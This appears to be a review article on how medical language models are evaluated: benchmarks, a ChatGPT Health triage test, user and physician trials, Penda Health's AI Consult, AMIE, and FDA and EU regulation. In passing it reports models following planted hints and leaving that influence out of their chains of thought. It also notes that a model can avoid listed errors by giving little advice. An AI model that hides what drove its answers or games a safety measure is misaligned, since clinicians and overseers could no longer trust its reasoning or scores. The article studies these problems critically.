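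Extra computation did little to improve accuracy or reduce high-risk errors. Eight models answered each question up to 20 times and kept their most common answer. When the models were given only the question, this raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. Groups of three models that voted on the answer did no better on average than their best member, and all three often chose the same wrong option. NOHARM's teams did better, perhaps because a reviewer can add something the first model left out, while a vote can only choose among the models' answers.

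With no added text, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. Some of these questions may be flawed, since all 34 models got the same two wrong. The high-risk labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of them and marked more options as dangerous. With a different labeller, the same answers could have given quite different high-risk error rates.

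### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each vignette in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, a friend's or relative's opinion, and obstacles to care such as insurance. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

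In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the model recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also sent 83 of 128 patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, though none of them to the emergency department. One emergency patient had asthma and had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. The model identified carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood, a sign of failing breathing, but concluded that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

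The 52% figure covers only two emergencies, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. During peer review the researchers added strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, and the model made no such errors in 128 responses. Combined, the two sets give 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Both percentages depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often the product misjudges emergencies in general.

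One referee objected in the study's *Peer Review File* that the figure of 960 responses makes the test look larger than it is, because most of the variations hardly affected the answers. Referees also doubted that patients' messages would read like the vignettes. The researchers replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each change, and that patients' own messages would probably be less complete. According to DHInsights, OpenAI objected that the test allowed only one message, whereas ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which it can ask questions.

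In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether making models choose a letter caused the errors. In an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Two other models showed nearly the same pattern, while both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

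On the original vignettes, the effect reversed. Together, six models rated 17% of emergencies as less urgent than they were with the original prompt, and 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. In all the free-text errors, the models recommended same-day care. The four-level scale has no category for this, and the graders placed it under "24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, which is useful advice that a single-letter answer can't include.

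Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Their results show that the error rate depends heavily on format, but not that format caused the original asthma errors. A fair retest would let ChatGPT Health ask questions and would cover many more emergencies.

The format is also unlikely to explain why the suicide warning failed. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results. Across seven suicide scenarios, each with and without such results, the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes.

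### Details that should not change the advice

A simple stress test is to change a detail that has no bearing on the right advice. In a false-premise test, for example, a researcher could ask how a fictional patient's "positive Harwick sign" affects treatment. The model should question the sign, which doesn't exist, but a poor model might explain what it means for the liver. An average score on ordinary questions can't reveal this weakness because those questions contain no invented findings.

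Half of the triage prompts included a milder version of the same test, in which the patient passed on a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. Where two adjacent levels of urgency were acceptable, these remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The effect was clear, but 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable, and only about half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. Models in the hint experiments followed the suggested answer far more often, but those prompts explicitly labelled that answer as correct.

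The distracting sentence in SaFE-Scale had a smaller effect. It raised high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%, even though the rest of the text still supported the right answer. NOHARM includes ten altered versions of each case, such as one with an extra item in the medical history that specialists had judged irrelevant to the advice. Every model did worse on these versions, but the clinical tools declined less than the general models.

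Demographic tests work the same way. Researchers change only the patient's race or sex and compare the recommendations. The change must be medically irrelevant to the case, which rules out changing the patient's sex in a case of abdominal pain, where it should affect the advice. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, earlier research by Omar and colleagues found that race and sex affected the recommendations of general-purpose models.

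ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients. A 14-point gap would be a serious injustice, so this result does not show that the model treats both groups equally.

### Why few listed errors do not establish safety

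A model can avoid nearly every error on a list by giving very little advice. On Med Evidence Bench's laboratory records, for example, models rarely made the listed critical errors but also seldom recommended the right next step. NOHARM's "do nothing" comparison makes no errors of commission, yet it risks severe harm in 37% of cases.

The rate also depends on what the list counts as dangerous. SaFE-Scale has a stricter label, "unsafe answer", for options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. With no added text, 1.8% of answers were unsafe and 12.0% were high-risk errors, and a developer could truthfully advertise either figure. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites another physician-led evaluation, in which 5–13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions were unsafe. That range can't be meaningfully compared with SaFE-Scale's figures because the two evaluations don't share a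 definition.

### How much a test can say about rare harm

Even with a perfect list, a small test can miss a rare error. If a model causes a certain harm with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with zero events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works well when n exceeds about 30. After 100 cases without a severe error, the true rate could still be about 3%.

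ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, but these came from only eight vignettes in 16 versions each. If the responses were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3/128, or 2.3%. If the versions of a vignette nearly always get the same answer, the test has closer to eight independent cases, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. The true bound is somewhere in between, and it applies only to emergencies as typical as these.

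NOHARM's 1,100 items have the same problem, because each of the 100 cases appears in 11 versions. A standard correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions per case and ρ measures how similar the results for one case are. Wu and colleagues report values of ρ between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 items are worth about 116 to 183 independent ones. The team allowed for this when calculating its margins of error.

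Small counts also make it hard to rank models by safety. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 seriously underestimated the urgency of one of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash three and Grok 4.1 five. These differences could easily be due to chance, and even ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of such errors could be as high as 9%.

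To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, a test would need about 30,000 independent cases without a single occurrence, more than 14 times the number of questions in CSEDB. A harm that rare could still affect many users of a popular product. DHInsights cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million daily users for ChatGPT Health. If each user faced a one-in-10,000 risk once a day, about 4,000 people a day would receive the harmful advice.

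## What happens when patients and clinicians use the models?

Someone who consults a model has to work out which facts matter, type them in, understand the reply and decide whether to believe it. A test that gives the model a complete case and marks its answer leaves out these steps. If the invented patient asks a chatbot why the new tablets cause nausea and never mentions the ultrasound, little in the question would prompt the model to bring up the liver. If it does, the patient may take it for a routine disclaimer.

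### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the models' medical knowledge is lost when members of the public use them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

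Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient in one or two of these scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the web or relied on their own knowledge. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

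| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

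On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario and 69% of the time in conversation, while participants included one in their answers about a third of the time. The rate fell by roughly 26 points in conversation and by another 34 or more between the conversation and the participant's answer. The second drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, while the conversations mentioned 2.21, so participants had fewer chances of a match. But participants also did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those the participants listed.

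Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Several people mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

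Neither of the usual tests, exam questions and simulated users, predicted these results. The researchers collected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found several cases in which a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When they repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participant, the simulated participants chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real participants.

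The simulated participants were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. A line fitted through the results would have had a slope of 1 if they had predicted people's scores perfectly, but the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and about zero for naming conditions. One likely reason is that a model playing a patient describes the case much the same way each time and includes details that a person would leave out. This is a concern for any test that relies on simulated patients, such as CRAFT-MD.

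These models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users would necessarily benefit. Their figures support this doubt. Working alone, the models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so better medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points. Most of the loss occurred when people used the models, and a newer model would have to reduce it by asking better questions and giving clearer advice. Current models may well do both, but there seems to be no published repeat of the experiment to test this. The closest evidence comes from NOHARM, where physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 still left out much of its good advice.

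The participants also weren't ill. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, though fear might make them read it less well.

### Physicians with written cases

Doctors should find it easier to pick out the relevant facts and judge the reply. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in late 2023 with 50 US physicians. All could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. For each case, they filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the whole grid.

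The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial didn't measure why the doctors fell short of the model. Poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions are all hypotheses. The comparison also favoured the model in some respects. The researchers had refined its prompt in advance and included the full case, while only eight of the 50 physicians used such a chatbot every week. The grid, like NOHARM's scoring, rewards completeness. The model's score comes from only three runs of the six cases, so its 16-point lead over the physicians without GPT-4 has an interval from 2 to 30 points.

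GPT-4 helped more in a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about treatment and follow-up in five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time. The review warns against concluding that models help more with management than with diagnosis, because the cases and scoring also differed. If the difference is real, one plausible reason is that a good management plan has many parts, and a model's list can remind a doctor of a forgotten one without challenging the diagnosis.

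Later trials tried to improve how physicians and models work together. *From Tool to Teammate* responded to Goh's result with a randomised trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while the physician was still questioning a simulated patient. Its discussion of earlier research suggests that models help more when physicians have had training in AI or when the model is part of a planned workflow. But it reports signs that physicians relied on the system too much. A suggestion made early in a consultation could plausibly narrow the questions a doctor asks afterwards.

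### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is accepting incorrect advice from a machine without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested for this bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

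The physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the planted errors. The second figure averages over good and bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the accuracy on the altered ones was about

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 ≈ 62%

or 54% if the calculation uses the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points. So wrong advice misled these physicians often, but they still got more than half of those cases right.

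The trial had no group that worked without advice, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did measure unaided accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that wrong AI advice in that study lowered accuracy below the unaided level, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often.

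Automation bias doesn't mean that doctors would be better off without a model. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and a doctor who consults it is right with probability r when the advice is right and w when it is wrong. Then

accuracy with the model = a × r + (1 − a) × w

With r = 0.905 and w = 0.62 from the trial in Pakistan, a doctor who is right 80% of the time unaided would gain from any model that is right more than about 63% of the time. The doctor would make fewer of the usual mistakes but would also make some new ones, in cases they would have got right alone.

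### Do explanations and citations help?

Ideally, an explanation raises both r and w by making good advice easier to accept and bad advice easier to reject. But it could also make all advice more persuasive, which would raise r and lower w. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its explanations move r from 0.905 to 0.93 and w from 0.62 to 0.45. Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 87.7% to 88.2%, even though the doctor corrects fewer of the model's mistakes. If an experiment reported only overall accuracy, readers would conclude that the explanations had helped.

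According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adding visual or written reasons to an AI system's decisions does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. That research covers AI systems in general. Language models may well be worse, because they write fluent reasons for almost anything, as the hint experiments showed. Members of the public may have even less basis for judging the advice they get. One of Bean's participants explained a decision with "the AI seemed pretty confident".

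The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. That is a good reason to quote the supporting passage, as *Verifiable by Construction* requires. But a citation can make an answer look reliable to a reader who never opens the source. Physicians in the OpenEvidence comparison rated the quality of sources they mostly couldn't see. A trial could settle the question by planting errors in a model's advice and randomly assigning clinicians to see it with no source, a link or a quotation. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with medical language models.

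### AI Consult in Nairobi

In all of these experiments with physicians, the cases were written or simulated, so nobody's health depended on the answer. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a model in everyday use at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and usually work without a doctor.

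The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. In the second version, GPT-4o automatically checks each section of the patient's record when the clinician finishes it and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the automatic check could raise the invented patient's liver results with a doctor who was thinking only about diabetes tablets.

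From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study's stated total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

The study also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell by 7.2 percentage points (1/13.9). If that is a 12.7% relative reduction, the rate fell from about 57% to 49%. The same calculation for diagnostic errors gives a fall from about 35% to 29%. These are useful improvements, but about half of the visits still had a treatment error by the panel's standards.

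There are several reasons for caution:

- The physicians judged the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete that record, so some of the improvement may be better notes and not better care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where the two are hardest to separate.
- Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Since they didn't know the groups, this probably hid some of the effect and is unlikely to have created it.
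- Penda coached the AI group, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with their peers'. In the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. The 13% is therefore the effect of the tool and the campaign together.
- OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician panel and took part in the analysis.

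When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. More than half of the visits without the tool had a treatment error, yet very few of the patients who answered were still unwell. Most common illnesses go away regardless of what the clinician prescribes, so a large drop in errors may hardly affect how patients feel a week later.

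### The randomised follow-up

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), made patient outcomes the main measure. Their trial at 16 Penda clinics began four days after the first study ended. Experts reviewed the patients' cases and decided whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
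|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 with AI Consult, 49 without | 52 with AI Consult, 51 without |
| Promotion of the tool | Coaching, peer champions and individual scores | No added incentives |
| Quality of decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan |
| Patient outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better, compared with 4.3% | Treatment failed in 2.2%, compared with 2.0% |

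The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests fewer failures with it. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, which could matter a great deal. The clinic in Zimmerman, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison reflects those differences as well as any effect of the tool. The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, and a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some scepticism. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

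Treatment failed in only 2% of the control group, so even a perfect tool could have helped just one patient in 50 by this measure. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on rarer events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients. The measure also misses benefits that take longer to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Without a diagnosis, a child like that might still look well two weeks later.

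The effect may also have been small because clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28.4%. Every alert came with a reason, but neither study tested a version without them, so it's unclear whether the reasons made any difference.

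The comparison may also understate how much the tool would help elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult, and the first study suggests that clinicians learn from it. During that study, the share of visits in the AI group whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians began to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them.

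The trial did find one practical gain, a drop in antibiotic spending of about $0.15 per patient, compared with $0.04 to run the model. The $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system. The rate at which clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever did not change significantly.

### AMIE with real patients

Unlike AI Consult, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) communicates directly with patients. It interviews them by text and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who used AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm. This study was separate from the *Science*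 experiments with o1.

No conversation had to be stopped. By the rule of three, the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk to begin with, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer. The supervising physicians interjected three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

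Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. It was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55.

AMIE may have influenced some of the final diagnoses used to measure its accuracy. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer was largely the judgement of a clinician who had usually been able to read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. Its influence on clinicians could explain the difference, but untested complaints may also be easier to diagnose.

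Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans about equally for safety and appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient, and many had also read AMIE's interview. AMIE's plans were never used, so the study couldn't measure their effect on patients.

AMIE seemed to affect the appointments. Clinicians who had been able to review the material rated it helpful in 75% of 44 survey responses, and in 57% they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. It is unknown whether those changes were improvements, because every patient used AMIE, leaving no comparison group. Brodeur and colleagues also cite research in which patients gave their history to a language model before seeing a specialist, which made consultations more efficient and improved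 ratings of how well their care was coordinated. Shorter or better organised appointments are worth having, but a trial would need to follow patients for longer to show whether they lead to fewer missed diagnoses.

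## What evidence do regulators and reporting standards require?

Neither US nor EU law generally requires a randomised trial like the one at Penda Health before doctors start using a medical language model. The evidence a developer needs depends mostly on whether the software counts as a medical device.

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some software that advises clinicians. The U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* sets the conditions, which the FDA groups into four. Software has to meet all of them:

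| Condition | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| It does not acquire or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory instrument or monitor | It may use the AST result in the record but not interpret the ultrasound image |
| It displays or analyses medical information | It uses the blood results and a guideline |
| It supports or advises a health care professional | It advises the doctor, not the patient |
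| It enables the professional to review the basis for its advice independently, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on that advice | The doctor can check why it suggests elastography |

Software that meets all four needs no FDA review, so its developer never has to prove to the agency that it works.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, and the agency issued a slightly corrected text on 29 January. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions not in the statute and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA made the changes without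 asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size.

The FDA has changed how it treats software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. It still considers this a device function, but does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate." Elastography and the ELF blood test are both reasonable for the invented patient, so a tool that recommended only elastography might not qualify.

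### Would a citation or a chain of thought be enough?

The FDA recommends that developers identify their sources (with a date or version for guidelines), list the inputs, describe the validation data and results in plain language, and point out missing patient information. A bare link to a guideline would therefore probably not meet the fourth condition. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The tool is a device because the doctor can't read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

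A better answer about the invented patient would quote the 2.67 threshold from a dated guideline and show the values behind the FIB-4 of 4.0. It would also confirm that the threshold applies at age 60 and mention that the record doesn't cover alcohol use. Such an answer, together with a proper account of how the developer validated the tool, could plausibly be enough.

It is less clear whether a chain of thought would help, because the "basis" for a recommendation could mean either the medical grounds for the advice or whatever caused the model to give it. Most of the FDA's recommendations fit the first meaning, and a doctor can check the medical grounds even if the model didn't use them. But in another example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the doctor can't tell which variables influenced its recommendations. Models in the hint experiments often left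 out such influences, so a chain of thought alone would be a poor way to meet this requirement. The guidance never mentions language models, so the question remains open.

In the same example, the developer of the mammogram tool disclosed that it had trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but not how the cases were distributed or whether the validation data were independent. The FDA considers that too little information for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to other patients. This is also a problem for general chatbots, whose developers usually disclose even less about their training data.

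The fourth condition also concerns the developer's intent, and doctors may still accept advice without checking it. The FDA discusses this tendency, called automation bias, and treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a doctor would have little time to review the basis for its advice. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, while a tool that suggests follow-up for a fatty liver may not be.

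The FDA can bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that the software's use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. The exception therefore shifts the burden of proof from the developer, who must supply evidence before releasing a device, to the FDA, which must supply evidence against exempt software that is already in use.

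### Devices that use generative AI

Software that advises patients does not qualify for this exception, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. A consumer chatbot's intended use determines whether it is a medical device, so developers have a reason to present it as a source of general information. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

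FDA (2026) asked for advice on such devices in August. Its discussion paper proposes basing requirements on how independently a device acts and how serious a mistake would be. Developers would put the device through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of physicians. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* describes the assessment's two parts as non-clinical benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

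As with licensing exams, a model that passes may lack a physician's other abilities, so the significance of a pass depends largely on how demanding the clinical part is. The FDA does not specify how demanding it is, and describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a discussion paper that sets no expectations about evidence.

A developer of a general model could also give the FDA a confidential file about the model that device makers could refer to. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. That requirement is sensible because the same model can perform quite differently with another prompt or a search tool.

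### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an outside organisation called a notified body must generally assess it before it is sold. The manufacturer must also evaluate the clinical evidence, monitor the product in use and report serious incidents. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exception for advice that a doctor can check.

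The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, automatic logs and human oversight. It treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* describes the Act as a new layer on top of device law.

In July 2026 an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* gives the delay as 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 12 months for products covered by Annex I:

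| Type of system | Old date | New date | Medical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Triage of emergency patients |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Diagnostic software that needs a notified body |

For most medical software, the relevant date is therefore August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms. Emergency triage software may have to meet the earlier date even if it is also a device. The postponement does not affect device law, which already applies.

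Industry groups wanted a single set of rules, and the Commission proposed taking medical devices largely out of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz reports that negotiators rejected this proposal in the final deal in May 2026. However, the Commission may limit individual AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection.

A planned revision of EU device law could matter more. It would put some software in lower risk classes, with less involvement of notified bodies, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*. Because the AI Act's high-risk status for devices depends on whether they need a notified body, software that no longer needed one could also escape the Act's high-risk duties.

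### What researchers should report

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should disclose. They don't set a passing score, and a paper can follow one perfectly while describing a dangerous model. Three are especially relevant:

| Guideline | Main use | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies that develop or evaluate language models | Model version, prompts, settings, data and how people labelled or graded the output |
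| MI-CLAIM-GEN (2025) | Research on generative models in medicine | Separation of training and test data, selection of patients, examination of the model and reproducibility |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early studies of AI decision support in live clinical settings | Users and their training, how the tool fits into care, errors, safety and changes made during the study |

TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN overlap considerably, and either would suit a benchmark study. DECIDE-AI predates ChatGPT and offers little guidance on prompts, but it covers the human factors in a study like the one of AMIE at the Boston clinic. A team testing a chatbot in a clinic would benefit from using it alongside TRIPOD-LLM.

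A sentence such as "the model scored 90%" leaves out nearly everything these guidelines cover. In an invented study of follow-up for possible liver scarring, a complete version might include:

| Missing detail | Completed version |
|---|---|
| Score | The model chose an acceptable next step in 180 of 200 cases |
| Version | The exact model identifier, with reasoning on and web search off |
| Prompt | The full text, written before the researchers saw the test cases |
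| Date | 3–5 November 2026 |
| Data | Unpublished records of 200 consecutive adults with type 2 diabetes at two clinics |
| Graders | Two liver specialists who did not know which model had answered (kappa 0.62), with a third to settle disagreements |
| Repeated runs | Five per case; the score ranged from 88% to 91%, and 14 cases received both acceptable and unacceptable answers |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval from 85% to 93% |
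| Subgroups | 149 of 160 patients aged 65 or under (93%) and 31 of 40 older patients (78%) |

The last row could change a clinic's decision. FIB-4 has a different lower threshold for patients over 65, and a model that didn't apply it would make most of its mistakes in that group. With only 40 older patients, the interval for their score runs from about 62% to 88%, so the clinic should test the model on more of them before drawing a conclusion. It would also need to know how many of the 20 errors could cause serious harm.

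### Checking a model after deployment

Even a complete report describes only one version of a model at one time, so a hospital that keeps using the model needs to keep checking it. This starts with a log of each question, the answer, the model version, any sources retrieved and what the clinician did. Without a record of the version, the hospital can't tell whether an update caused a run of mistakes.

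Clinicians should then review a random sample of cases, because incident reports miss errors that nobody notices. If a reply about diabetes tablets never mentions the liver, the doctor has no reason to report it. But random samples can easily miss rare errors. If 1% of answers contain a serious error, a review of 100 answers has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of including at least one.

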